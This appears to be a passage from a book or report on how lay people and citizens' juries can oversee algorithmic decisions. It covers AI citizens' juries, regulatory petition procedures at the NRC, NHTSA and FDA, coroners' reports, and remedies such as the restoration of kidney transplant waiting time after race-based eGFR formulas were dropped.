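The British sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans thought their colleagues had drawn the wrong lesson from such cases. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), they objected to the phrase "lay expertise" because, in their view, the sheep farmers were experts on hill sheep, only without certificates. Collins and Evans call the ability to do a field's work contributory expertise. The activists had mainly acquired interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field competently with its specialists.

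Collins and Evans would give authority over the technical part of a decision only to people with relevant experience, whether or not they have qualifications. Everyone else would take part in the political part, as citizens with the same rights as any scientist. Someone who lives beside a plant has a strong interest in its safety, but that interest does not give them technical knowledge of the plant.

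Wynne replied in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) that Collins and Evans took the technical question for granted. Someone has to choose a question before anyone can decide who is qualified to answer it, and Wynne wanted the public to help choose. In 1986 the scientists asked when caesium levels in lamb would fall below the limit. The farmers also needed to know whether their farms could survive the wait, and a soil chemist is no more qualified than anyone else to say which question matters more.

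These views are easier to reconcile than the tone of the dispute suggests. Collins and Evans are persuasive about who should check a calculation, and Wynne about who should decide what to calculate. A patient who joins a panel on organ allocation after six years of dialysis may know why some people miss hospital appointments, even though a scoring formula counts those absences against them. Her experience does not equip her to check the formula's survival estimates, but she could reasonably ask why it ranks patients by expected survival at all.

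### Juries and lay judges in court

Courts offer a harder test of lay competence, because jurors decide disputed facts and a professional judge hears the same evidence. *Judgment by Peers* (Hans, Diamond and colleagues, 2024) reports that almost two-thirds of the world's countries use lay people to decide at least some criminal cases. In an American study published in 1966, Kalven and Zeisel compared criminal juries' verdicts with those the judges said they would have reached. The verdicts matched in almost three-quarters of cases, and later research has found similar rates of agreement. Most disagreements arose when the evidence was evenly balanced, and in those cases juries were more lenient than judges.

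This is reassuring, but agreement with judges doesn't prove that juries are accurate. Suppose judge and jury agree in 75 percent of trials. If every defendant is either guilty or innocent, either the judge or the jury must be wrong in each of the other 25 percent, so their error rates add up to at least 25 percent. If judges are wrong in 5 percent of all trials, juries are wrong in at least 20 percent. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone how the errors divide between them. Some of the disagreements may not be about facts, since a lenient jury may want more proof before it convicts, and how much proof to demand is partly a question of values.

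Many trials also depend on whether to believe a witness, which people have to decide in ordinary life. Statistics are less familiar. For example, software might flag 90 percent of hospital patients who are getting worse and wrongly flag 5 percent of the others. If 20 in every 1,000 patients are getting worse, it will flag 18 of them and 49 of the others, so only about 27 percent of its alarms will be right. Many people, including some doctors, would guess close to 90 percent. A panel that made this mistake would badly overestimate the software, and a high rate of agreement in ordinary criminal trials is no evidence that a panel would avoid it.

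Lay people are less independent when they sit beside professionals. On mixed courts, which are common in continental Europe, lay and professional judges decide cases together with equal votes. Hans and colleagues report that the professionals dominate the discussion and the lay judges rarely disagree with them. Lay judges usually have not seen the case file beforehand, and a professional runs the hearing. A classic German study found that lay judges rarely influenced verdicts on guilt, though they had some influence on sentences. They speak more freely when they know the subject or the professional judge asks for their opinion.

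Prejudice is another problem, as it is for professional judges. Researchers disagree about how far myths about rape affect jurors' verdicts, and the few tests of courtroom instructions against unconscious bias have had mixed results. Members of a varied group can challenge each other's assumptions, but in several countries the people who select lay judges tend to choose older, better-educated men.

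A panel reviewing software could resemble either a jury or a mixed court. In a typical American or English trial, the jury hears two sides, each with a lawyer who challenges the other's case. A panel whose only witness is the utility's own engineer is more like a lay judge who depends on the professional judge. An opposing expert would help. The members could also discuss the evidence alone before the engineer joins them, which Hans and colleagues want researchers to study in mixed courts.

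### Two British juries on accuracy and explanation

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two citizens' juries that met in early 2019, one in Coventry and one in Manchester. The juries had to decide whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate.

Each jury had 18 members, who met for five days and received £500 plus expenses. They had answered advertisements, mostly on a job website, and the organisers chose 36 of the 451 applicants to match the English population as closely as they could. The selection drew only on volunteers, although the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that facilitated the juries, describes it as random.

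The jurors learned about AI and data protection law, then heard one expert argue for performance and another for explanation. They then chose between three imaginary systems for each of four kinds of decision. System A was less accurate than a human expert but gave a full explanation. System B was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation, and system C was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation. The table shows how the 36 jurors voted.

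| Decision | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing between a criminal charge and rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, the jurors cared most about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. They noted that doctors do not usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke, and felt a transplant patient mainly needs to know that there is a match. They thought an explanation would be more useful to a rejected job applicant, who could use it to improve the next application. They also considered the data about applicants and offenders more subjective than the medical data, and thought explanations would help people spot bias.

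The choice of witnesses may explain some of the difference. In the medical cases, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker who supports people after strokes. In the other cases, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. Hearing from a rejected job applicant might have changed some votes. van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one, in which case there is no need to trade accuracy for simplicity.

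They conclude that lawmakers should not give people a right to an explanation regardless of field or circumstances. That is a fair reading of the votes, but they do not show that patients would give up the ability to challenge a decision. The jurors were not weighing accuracy against access to their own records or a second opinion. For a patient like Marian Doyle, access to the records would be worth more than an explanation.

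In the kidney vote, one juror called system C the fairest because it considered only the suitability of the organ. But somebody had to decide that suitability should count for more than, say, years spent waiting, and calling the result "accurate" takes that decision for granted.

Even so, the jurors noticed a problem that a specialist might have missed. People have to be fairly well to receive a kidney, so there is little information about how sicker patients would have fared with one, and software trained on the existing records could underestimate how well they would do. The home-care programme that refused Rosa Keller might have a similar gap in its information about the people it refuses.

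### Health juries in Ireland and Australia

Ireland's jury on AI in healthcare had a much broader subject. IPPOSI, a national patients' platform, organised the jury, whose 24 members met between September and December 2024. Ryan (2025), in *Calls for a regulator to oversee AI use in healthcare*, summarises their 25 recommendations. The jurors supported the early use of good, low-risk tools under human supervision. They accepted the automatic use of people's health data to train AI, provided people were clearly told and could opt out.

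The jurors also asked for two new public bodies. A statutory regulator would license AI in healthcare, set standards and punish breaches. A separate commissioner would protect patients' interests and run a complaints process for the public. Someone like Marian Doyle could then complain about an AI system to a body that neither uses nor licenses it. The recommendations are sensible, but many could have come from a committee of officials, so they are better evidence of what the jurors wanted than of any special knowledge they had.

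Australia held a national jury on AI in healthcare in March and April 2023. According to the University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens’ Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare*, organisers chose 30 people at random to reflect the population by age, gender, ancestry, education and place of residence. They asked the jurors when, if ever, Australian health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease.

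The jurors spent just over two weeks watching recorded evidence from four experts and discussing it online, then met in Sydney for a weekend starting on Friday afternoon. One expert explained how AI works, another explained how screening and diagnosis work, and the other two covered the benefits and harms of AI in healthcare. The organisers published the jurors' questions to the experts in the University of Wollongong's *Community Jury on Artificial Intelligence in Health*. These questions are unusually good evidence of how lay people approach technical claims.

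The jurors raised several questions that a professional auditor might ask. They asked whether the shortage of studies meant that everyone was relying on developers' own claims about the accuracy of their products, and what happens when software that looks for one disease misses another. They also asked whether a tool meant only to assist could become "de facto autonomous" once its operator came to trust it, which is a good description of automation bias.

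One juror drew on experience to question promoters' claim that AI will improve healthcare in remote areas. The juror pointed out that many remote places have no scanner, so patients would still have to travel hundreds of kilometres for the scan, to a place that would have specialists.

The experts had raised some of these problems in their talks, so the jurors did not think of every question unaided. Asking whether a developer's figures are reliable is also much easier than finding out. Still, the list shows that after a few days of preparation, people with no special training can identify which claims need checking.

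### A Brussels jury on rationing electricity

*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a jury of Brussels residents that considered a hypothetical AI system for sharing out electricity during a brownout, when there is too little power for everyone.

An outside organisation recruited about 100 volunteers online and in the street, and an algorithm drew a balanced sample of 20. Only 14 came to the first session, 12 to the second and 9 to the last, although the jurors were paid. The sessions took place at weekends and lasted eight hours each. The absentees may well have been people with children, shift work or poor health, who would have had the most to say about losing power.

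The jurors heard from a computer scientist and a legal scholar, wrote stories about a future with the system, and ranked households and values. In one exercise they had to choose which of two fictional households should keep its electricity. They found this upsetting, and the discussion moved towards the idea that some dilemmas may be too complex for AI to resolve.

They finished with seven principles. The system must:

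- guarantee everyone's primary needs
- redistribute power in favour of disadvantaged people
- not cut anyone off without validating the situation
- exclude discriminatory data
- collect as little data as it can while still working properly
- let people audit its algorithms in plain language
- take users' objections into account

The rule about validation could save the resident with the oxygen machine, whom the utility may not know about. But the principles don't settle the hardest choices, and an engineer would still have to decide which principle to set aside. In a severe enough shortage, operators couldn't meet everyone's primary needs. Checking on each household takes time, which they may not have when the grid is failing, and requires collecting personal data, which would violate another principle.

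Pop Stefanija and Heyman largely blame the jury's design, including their own part in it. Because the project that funded the jury was about AI, they had told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should ration electricity at all. One juror complained that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". They also did not invite members of local energy-sharing groups as witnesses, partly because of their assumptions about who counts as an expert.

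The system did not exist either, so the researchers had no answers when jurors kept asking what data it would use and how it would decide. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that the result looked much like the abstract lists of principles from companies and expert committees that the jury was supposed to improve on.

This supports Wynne's side of the argument with Collins and Evans. The organisers left the priorities open but treated the use of AI as settled, although the residents were equally entitled to an opinion on both. A better jury might have compared the software with simple alternatives, such as cutting power to each district in turn for an hour. It could also have used a draft ranking with real numbers, so that members could see who would lose power under each rule.

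### Patient panels for health data

Patients could be more specific about a product that was already designed. In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed a way to involve patients in decisions about the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned collection of NHS scans that developers could use to train and test AI.

A team that wanted the data would first write an assessment of how its product might help or harm people. It would then present the product at a workshop to a panel of patients and other members of the public, who would suggest benefits and harms the team had missed. The team would revise its assessment, and the committee in charge of access would consider it when deciding whether to release the data.

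The panel would have had no veto, but developers would have met it while they still needed something from the health service, which would probably have made them more attentive than after launch. The plan also gave patients the suitable job of looking for overlooked effects on people like themselves, without being expected to verify the model's accuracy.

The government announced a pilot when the Institute published its proposal, but the announcement does not show that a panel ever reviewed a real application. The scheme is therefore a useful model, but it provides no evidence of how well patients would review applications.

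### How well lay people perform each task

The case for letting lay people set values is strong, although their competence at this is hard to measure because there are no agreed correct answers. The jurors in Coventry and Manchester gave relevant reasons and distinguished sensibly between decisions about strokes and decisions about job applications. The two juries also voted similarly on three of the four decisions, which suggests that the results did not depend only on who took part.

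On job applications, though, Manchester's 18 votes split equally between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 went to system B. If a company had consulted only one of these juries, its policy would have depended on which city it chose. A regulator should therefore hold several juries before treating their answer as the public's view, and should worry if they disagree.

Good evidence also shows that lay people can find overlooked facts, but most of it concerns people with long experience of the matter. Cumbria's farmers had spent their lives with hill sheep, and the activists knew patients who were cheating on trials. Both cases are also famous because the outsiders were right, so they prove that such knowledge exists but don't show how often a typical panel would have it.

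A lottery is a poor way to find relevant knowledge that few people have. If one resident in 200 depends on electrical medical equipment at home, a randomly chosen jury of 24 has only about an 11 percent chance of including at least one. The organisers of a jury on power rationing should therefore call such residents as witnesses, or reserve seats for them and fill the rest by lottery.

The evidence for lay people's ability is weakest when it comes to auditing technical claims. Lay people can ask good questions about a claim, as the Australian jurors did, and can notice when a measurement is visibly unreliable. Agreement between judges and juries suggests that they can also weigh competing witnesses fairly well. But none of these AI juries had to decide whether a developer's accuracy figure was true, and the British jurors worked with figures that the organisers had made up. The activists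 who could argue with virologists had studied the subject for far longer than any jury sits.

Researchers could test this by planting errors in a safety report, much as others have done with radiologists and doctors, and giving the same report to several panels. Half of the panels could consult an independent engineer. If those panels found many more of the errors, a regulator would have good reason to pay for an engineer before paying for a longer jury.

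## Duties to answer petitions and recommendations

The Brussels jurors produced seven principles for rationing electricity, but no law obliged anyone to answer them. A panel that finds a real fault still depends on somebody else to fix it, so it matters what response duty that body is under. In rising order of strength, a law can require a body to:

- acknowledge that it has received a request
- reply by a deadline
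- give reasons for its decision
- act, or explain why it will not
- act

Virtix missed the 72-hour deadline in the WISeR trial. Alaska's five-day rule requires giving reasons, and an insurer that loses an external review has to act.

A duty to give reasons only requires a regulator to justify its answer to whatever it was asked. A duty to act or explain applies once someone with recognised authority has identified a danger. The recipient must then say what it will do and when, or justify doing nothing. A law can also require a full answer without setting a deadline, as the rules for the US nuclear regulator do.

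### Petitioning the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants. Under section 2.206 of its rules, any person may ask it to modify, suspend or revoke a licence, or to take other suitable action. Petitioners don't have to live near the plant or show that it has harmed them. Seven NRC employees once filed a petition as private citizens, according to *UCS's Lochbaum*, a post by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear.

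The regulation *Requests for action under this subpart*, in the eCFR, requires a petition to specify the action requested and the facts behind it. The director of the responsible NRC office must then start the requested proceeding or refuse in writing, with reasons, "within a reasonable time". The commissioners who head the agency have 25 days to review a refusal for abuse of discretion on their own initiative, but they will not consider a petitioner's request for review.

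A petition has to pass two stages before a director considers it. Under the NRC's staff manual, *Review Process for 10 CFR 2.206 Petitions* (2019), staff first screen out requests made by phone, general opposition to nuclear power, and proposals to change the rules. They also screen out requests from anyone who wants to stay anonymous, though a separate programme for allegations can protect a worker's identity. A board of managers and specialists then decides whether to accept the petition, which must contain facts strong enough to justify further inquiry. If the NRC has already resolved the issue, the petitioner needs significant new information. The NRC still replies to people whose petitions the board rejects, but treats their requests as ordinary correspondence.

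In *Commission Briefing 10 CFR 2.206 Process*, Ellen Ginsberg (2018), a lawyer for the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, gave the commissioners a summary of the staff's time goals. Staff should accept or close a petition within 90 days of its assignment, propose a decision within another 120, and issue the final one within 45 days after comments close. These periods add up to more than eight months, plus the comment period, and managers can extend them. The goals are internal, so missing one does not break the rule's only legal time limit, a "reasonable time".

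### How often petitions lead to action

Ginsberg counted 412 petitions since 1975. The NRC granted 95 of them at least in part (23 percent) and denied 266 outright (65 percent). It denied the other 51 (12 percent) but took some action that addressed or resolved the problem. On this count, some action followed about 35 percent of petitions.

The share for all petitions filed is probably lower. NRC staff had counted 387 formal decisions by June 2012, and people filed 38 more petitions in fiscal years 2013 to 2016. That makes at least 425, so Ginsberg's 412 cannot include every petition filed. It seems to leave out most of those that never reached a director's decision. That would also help explain why, according to a 1995 version of the staff manual quoted in Miranda's *10 CFR 2.206 Process* (2018), the NRC had granted only about 10 percent of submitted petitions, even in part.

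The 2012 count comes from a dispute inside the NRC. A licensing board, a panel of the agency's judges, had asked staff to list the petitions that won the substantive relief they sought. The staff listed 142 decisions in which any action had been taken, including some where the action predated the decision. In its *Memorandum and Order*, the board complained that the action in many, if not most, of these was plainly not substantive.

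The staff found only two petitions that the NRC granted in full. One alleged that the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California had violated antitrust conditions in its licences. The NRC waited for a court to rule on related issues, then told the company to submit a report on how it was complying with the ruling.

Ginsberg's figures include 146 petitions followed by some action, only four more than the staff listed in 2012, although the total number of petitions rose by 25. The two counts may use different categories, but they are not evidence that petitions were becoming more effective.

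The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) found that none of the 38 petitions from fiscal years 2013 to 2016 had led to an order. Ginsberg replied that orders are the most extreme remedy and a poor measure of success. This is fair, because an operator may repair a fault after an inspector's visit without an order. But Ginsberg also said that petitions often duplicate work NRC staff have already begun. If so, some of the action in the 35 percent would have happened without the petitions.

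### A petition about $120 million

A recent case shows what a petitioner can get from the process. Holtec owns the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan, which had shut permanently before the company decided to restart it. In December 2023 three campaign groups accused Holtec of using money set aside for dismantling the plant to keep it ready for a restart. The commissioners refused the groups' request for a hearing but sent the accusation to the petition process.

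According to NRC's *Holtec Palisades, LLC; Holtec Decommissioning International, LLC; Palisades Nuclear Plant; Petition* (2025), the review board told the groups in February 2024 that it was inclined to reject the petition because inspectors had already dealt with Holtec's spending in 2022, and it offered them a public meeting. At the meeting in April, the groups brought up a report Holtec had filed 12 days earlier that mentioned $120 million in dismantling costs. The NRC had not fully reviewed that report, so the board changed its mind and accepted that part of the petition.

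It then put the petition on hold until inspectors and financial staff had finished their own reviews. The final decision came in August 2025, 20 months after the petition. According to the decision, Holtec had spent the $120 million but not yet withdrawn it from the fund, and planned to do so in 2040 and 2041. By the end of 2023, the company had withdrawn $23 million.

Inspectors found just over $57,000 of improper charges to the fund, which they attributed to carelessness, and Holtec paid the money back. The petition didn't prompt this finding, because the inspectors had first raised the issue two months before the groups filed. The groups did get a public explanation of the $120 million, which they can compare with Holtec's later reports. They got it by reading a financial report closely and attending a meeting, which people without technical training can do.

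### Changes since the audit

The inspector general found that staff generally followed their guidance but struggled with vague criteria. For example, they could reject a petition if a "proceeding" was under way, but nobody had clearly defined the word. The NRC had promised in 2003 to assess the process periodically, but the auditors found no formal assessment. In a sample of four petitions, staff had contacted one petitioner 26 days late, and one proposed decision was 56 days late. Some staff had spent more than 150 hours on a single petition.

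Petitioners also complained that the staff reviewing a challenge to an NRC decision could be the same people who had made it. Medicare Advantage plans are not allowed to handle appeals this way. The auditors reported the complaint but made no recommendation. Staff and petitioners correctly told them that the process was not meant for appeals, but that does not make the reviewers more independent.

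The NRC accepted the audit's recommendations to assess the process formally and clarify the criteria, according to *Status of Recommendations* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2018). Its 2019 manual rewrote the criteria and made a named coordinator responsible for periodic assessments. It also moved the board's first assessment ahead of the meeting with petitioners, which helped the Palisades groups because they knew which objection they had to overcome. The NRC dealt with one missed target partly by relaxing it. The old goal was for the board to hold its first meeting within two weeks of receipt, while the manual allows three weeks from assignment.

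Petitions still move slowly. NRC's *Quarterly 10 CFR 2.206 Status Report* (2026) lists two petitions open at the end of 2025, both about restarting Palisades. They were eight and six months old, and the board had not yet decided whether to accept either. A federal government shutdown that autumn may have caused some of the delay.

The older case consisted of 13 submissions by Alan Blind on subjects such as fire protection and the plant's steam generators. Blind withdrew seven of them after the NRC issued some of the licensing decisions needed for the restart. The other case came from five campaign groups worried about repairs to steam generator tubes. More than seven months after filing, they received the *Third Status Update on the NRC Staff Evaluation* (Galvin, 2026). The NRC had told both sets of petitioners in September that immediate action was unwarranted. Its licensing work could therefore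 continue while they waited, so a late answer harms petitioners much more than the operator.

### Why courts rarely review a refusal

The group Public Watchdogs petitioned the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to suspend the decommissioning of San Onofre, a closed nuclear plant on the California coast where used fuel remains in storage. When the NRC refused, the group went to a federal appeals court. The court dismissed the case, *Public Watchdogs v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, in January 2021 without deciding whether the storage was safe.

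They relied on *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision that also began with a petition. Prisoners facing execution had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of drugs in lethal injections, a purpose for which it had not approved them. The FDA declined, and the Court held that an agency's decision not to enforce the law is presumptively unreviewable. An agency can't pursue every violation, and it is better placed than a judge to decide how to use its limited staff. When it doesn't act, it also isn't using its coercive power against anyone.

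A petitioner can overcome this presumption in two ways, and Public Watchdogs tried both. One is to show that the agency has a policy so extreme that it has in effect abandoned its statutory duties. The judges pointed out that the NRC had studied storing fuel at reactor sites indefinitely, certified the storage system used at San Onofre, and inspected the work there. They said the group's criticisms might have been valid but fell far short of showing that the NRC had abandoned its duties.

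The other way is to find a law that limits the agency's discretion clearly enough for a judge to apply it. Public Watchdogs could not point to any such law. Section 2.206 requires the NRC to answer a petition but does not specify when it must grant one. Petitioners also have no right to a hearing, as the Fourth Circuit's *Wells Eddleman v. Nuclear Regulatory Comm'n* (1987) indicates.

The wording of a rule can therefore determine whether going to court is of any use to the public. Suppose a law allowed the regulator to restrict a driverless car if it considered the braking software unsafe. A judge would have few criteria for judging a decision not to act. If the law instead required the regulator to restrict any car that failed to detect more than a stated share of pedestrians in an official test, a petitioner with the test results would have a much stronger case. However, a fixed limit may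 be set at the wrong level or become outdated as the software improves.

American courts can compel an agency to take an action it has unreasonably delayed, so a petitioner can sue for an answer even where a court would not review the answer itself. A fixed deadline makes it easier to argue that a delay is unreasonable, though judges don't automatically enforce missed deadlines.

### Petitions about vehicle defects

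Under Title 49, section 30162 of the U.S. Code, any interested person may petition the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, to start a proceeding on whether to order a manufacturer to deal with a safety defect. NHTSA must grant or deny the petition within 120 days. If it grants the petition, it must start the proceeding promptly, and if it denies the petition, it must publish its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette.

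The statute sets no penalty for missing the deadline. Granting a petition only starts an inquiry, which may end without a recall. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988), a federal appeals court applied *Heckler v. Chaney* to NHTSA and held that it could not review the agency's refusal to grant a petition.

In March 2019 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, petitioned NHTSA about automatic emergency braking in the Nissan Rogue. Drivers had complained that their cars braked hard with nothing in front of them. NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 550,000 vehicles that September, well after the 120 days had passed. By then Nissan had offered owners a software update that it said improved the system. Nissan did this without a formal order, but the petition may not have prompted it, because the company already had complaints from its own customers.

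An investor who was betting against Tesla's shares filed another petition, alleging that the company's cars accelerated by themselves. NHTSA denied it in January 2021, after more than a year, and published its finding that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Published refusals like this are also useful to the public, because other drivers can see what the regulator examined and anyone who disagrees can challenge a specific conclusion.

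Petitioning suits complaints about a driverless car's braking threshold better than most other routes do. A petitioner can act before anyone is hurt, need not have been injured, and can complain about every car with the same software at once. However, the facts are hard to get because the manufacturer holds most of the data.

### Petitioning the FDA about an opioid risk score

NarxCare is software that analyses a patient's prescriptions for controlled drugs and gives doctors and pharmacists scores, including one for the risk of an overdose. A high score can make it harder for someone in pain to get medicine, and the patient may never learn that the score exists. In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy, a non-profit group, petitioned the FDA to warn NarxCare's maker, Bamboo Health, and have the software recalled. The group argued that NarxCare was a medical device and that the company was selling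 it unlawfully.

Any interested person can file a "citizen petition" with the FDA. Section 10.30 of the agency's rules gives it 180 days to respond, but it can meet that deadline by sending a tentative letter explaining why it hasn't reached a decision.

The FDA takes the position that requests for enforcement against a particular company fall outside the citizen petition procedure, so it can deny such a petition without saying whether the software is a medical device or whether its scores are accurate. *Heckler v. Chaney* would make that denial hard to challenge in court. A petitioner might do better to ask for a general rule or a clearer definition, because courts can more readily review a refusal to make a rule, though they still give agencies a lot of latitude.

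### Coroners' reports in England and Wales

Coroners in England and Wales investigate deaths that were violent or unnatural or whose cause is unknown. If an investigation reveals a continuing risk to other people's lives and the coroner thinks someone should act, Schedule 5 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 requires the coroner to report the risk to whoever may have the power to act. This is called a report to prevent future deaths. A family can ask for one, but only the coroner can issue it.

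The recipient of a coroner's report has 56 days to reply in writing, unless the coroner allows longer. Under the Coroners (Investigations) Regulations 2013, the reply must give details of any action taken or proposed, with a timetable, or explain why the recipient proposes none. If triage software had contributed to a death, the coroner could send a report to both the hospital and the software company, and both would have to reply.

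There is no penalty for ignoring a report. Researchers have repeatedly found that a large share of published reports have no published reply. Some organisations may have replied without the letter appearing online, but neither a family nor another hospital with the same software can easily tell whether a report went unanswered or the reply was not published.

A hospital could reply to a coroner's report by the deadline, promise to retrain its staff, and never do it. The coroner's role largely ends with the report, and the law gives nobody the job of checking later whether organisations have done what they promised.

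The four procedures compare as follows.

| Procedure | Who can start it | Time limit | What the answer must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC petition | Anyone | A "reasonable time" | The requested proceeding, or written reasons for refusing |
| Vehicle-defect petition | Any interested person | 120 days | A grant or denial, with published reasons for a denial |
| FDA citizen petition | Any interested person | 180 days | A decision, or a tentative response explaining the delay |
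| Coroner's report | A coroner | 56 days, which the coroner can extend | Action with a timetable, or an explanation for doing nothing |

### Is a duty to reply empty without a duty to act?

Critics of these procedures have good evidence in the record of the NRC, which had fully granted two petitions in 37 years, one of which led to a report about antitrust. Staff can spend weeks writing a careful refusal that changes nothing at the plant. A regulator might even prefer this arrangement, because it can say that anyone may petition while remaining free to refuse almost every request.

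Such a duty can still have some effect. The Palisades board changed its position after hearing from the petitioners, and it had to give a public answer about money that the NRC had not finished reviewing. The NRC also denied 51 petitions while acting on the problem, and a count of granted petitions would treat all of these as failures. Some of that action was probably already under way, but probably not all of it.

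No one knows how many of the 51 made a difference, but the NRC could find out. On the day a petition arrives, staff could record what they already know about the problem and what they plan to do. When they close the petition, they could compare that record with what happened. A regulator of AI systems could do the same from its first petition, with little extra work.

Letting every petitioner force action also has a drawback, because anyone can file, including people who are mistaken or who stand to gain from a company's losses. If a petition alone obliged NHTSA to order a recall, the investor's complaint could have led to the recall of a great many Teslas for a fault that the regulator did not find. A duty to act makes more sense after an independent body has examined the evidence, as happens when a reviewer overturns an insurer's refusal.

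### What gives a duty force

Publishing petitions and their status is the easiest way to put pressure on an organization to answer them. The NRC posts petitions, decisions and regular status reports on its website, so outsiders can see that two Palisades petitions missed the 90-day goal. A utility's regulator could publish a similar list of every objection to the rationing software, with the date of each answer. This works best when someone keeps checking the list. A permanent council with paid staff would probably notice an overdue reply, but a citizens' jury will have disbanded by then.

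A duty to answer is stronger when missing the deadline automatically triggers a consequence. When a Medicare Advantage plan misses the deadline for an urgent appeal, the case moves to an independent reviewer without the patient doing anything. At Palisades, by contrast, the restart could proceed while the petitions were still pending.

Access to a court helps most when the law sets a date or a standard that a judge can apply. But litigation is slow and expensive, and as Public Watchdogs found, a court may never reach the question the petitioner cares about. A good default would help most residents more than a right to sue.

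A duty to consult a citizen council about rationing software could include such a default. Except in an emergency, a change to the order of priorities would not take effect until the utility had answered the council's objections in writing, which would give the utility a reason to reply quickly. The council would need a short deadline for objecting, because otherwise it could delay a change indefinitely by raising new objections.

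## Remedies for one person and for everyone affected

An organisation that accepts it made a mistake still has to decide how much to put right. Rosa Keller, the invented applicant for home care, lost her case because a nurse typed the wrong mobility score. The narrowest remedy is to reverse the refusal. But if the wrong score stays on file, the software may refuse her again at her next assessment. Correcting the record prevents that. It also protects her in any other service that uses the file, provided someone passes the correction on.

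Neither remedy makes up for the months she went without help. Compensation can do so in money, for instance by covering the cost of a private carer or of an injury from a fall. It is the only remedy left for some claimants, such as the estate of Gene Lokken in the nH Predict lawsuit.

If the refusal came from a fault in the software, other people will have suffered from it too. The programme could rerun its past decisions with the fault corrected and offer care to everyone it had wrongly refused, without waiting for them to complain. It could also change the software or stop using it, which would protect future applicants but would not help past ones unless the programme also reran their cases.

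### How a successful appeal can leave the fault in place

Suppose the home-care software treats a blank in the falls box as no falls, and this causes 50 wrongful refusals a year. If people appealed and won at the rates Medicare Advantage insurers reported for 2024, about six of the 50 would appeal and about five would get their care. The other 45 or so would not, and the software would keep making the same mistake.

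An appeal reviewer normally has authority over only one file. She can fill in a missing entry and approve the care without learning that the missing entry caused the refusal. If she does notice, she may have nobody to tell. Applicants have little reason to pursue the matter once their care is approved, and the programme may find it cheaper to approve care for the five people who appealed than to look for the other 45 affected.

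A better procedure would require reviewers to record why each reversed decision was wrong. If the cause could have affected other people, the programme would have to search for them. American kidney hospitals have carried out a similar search nationwide.

### The American kidney formula

Doctors usually estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. This estimate is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, and a lower figure means worse kidney function. An American adult can start accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant, which raises their priority, once their eGFR falls to 20 or they begin dialysis.

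Some of the formulas gave Black patients a higher eGFR than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. For a man with a creatinine level, c, above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, a widely used formula from 2009 was:

eGFR = 141 × (c / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age, multiplied by 1.159 if he was Black

Leonard Hayes, an invented example, is a 50-year-old Black man with a creatinine level of 3.6. Without the race adjustment, his eGFR is 18.6, low enough to start accruing waiting time for a transplant. With it, his eGFR is 21.5, so he has to wait until his kidneys get worse and the adjusted figure falls to the threshold of 20, when the unadjusted one would be 17.3. If he loses two points a year, he starts accruing time about 16 months later than a white man with identical blood tests. A formula introduced in 2021 has no race adjustment and puts his eGFR at 19.7.

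The formal push for change came from professional and patient organisations, not from an individual appeal. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force in 2020, which recommended a race-neutral formula. Two committees of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, then proposed banning race-based calculations. OPTN's board approved the ban in June 2022, and it took effect that July.

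The ban changed the system but did not revise past decisions, so someone like Leonard, who was already on the list with a late starting date, kept that date. The committees therefore made a second proposal, which the board approved unanimously in December 2022, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*.

### How hospitals restored the lost time

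From January 2023, every kidney transplant hospital had a year to review its waiting list, notify patients and apply to backdate the waiting time of those affected. According to OPTN's *FAQs about eGFR Waiting Time Modifications*, the hospital had to document that the patient's eGFR was above 20 with the race adjustment and would have been 20 or less without it. Patients did not have to discover the error or file an appeal, though OPTN said some might be able to supply old results.

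The deadline seems to have prompted hospitals to finish. Halfway through the year, only 12 of 232 hospital programmes had told OPTN that they had finished. By 4 January 2024, all 230 programmes then active had done so, according to OPTN (2024).

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the results using data on 181,314 transplant candidates, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). By June 2025, 21,119 Black candidates had regained waiting time. The median gain was 1.7 years, which is substantial given an average wait of three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). BlackDoctor's *Correcting Race-Based Kidney Equations Led to More Kidney Transplants for Black Candidates* puts the total at 51,061, evidently in years, which averages about 2.4 years each. Some people gained far more than the median, including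 Craig Merritt, who told the American Kidney Fund that he got a kidney in 2023, days after learning of a four-year credit.

epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026) reports that the policy was associated with a short-term increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The study compared transplant rates before and after the change, so something else could have contributed. But extra waiting time directly raises a patient's priority, so the policy probably caused at least some of the increase.

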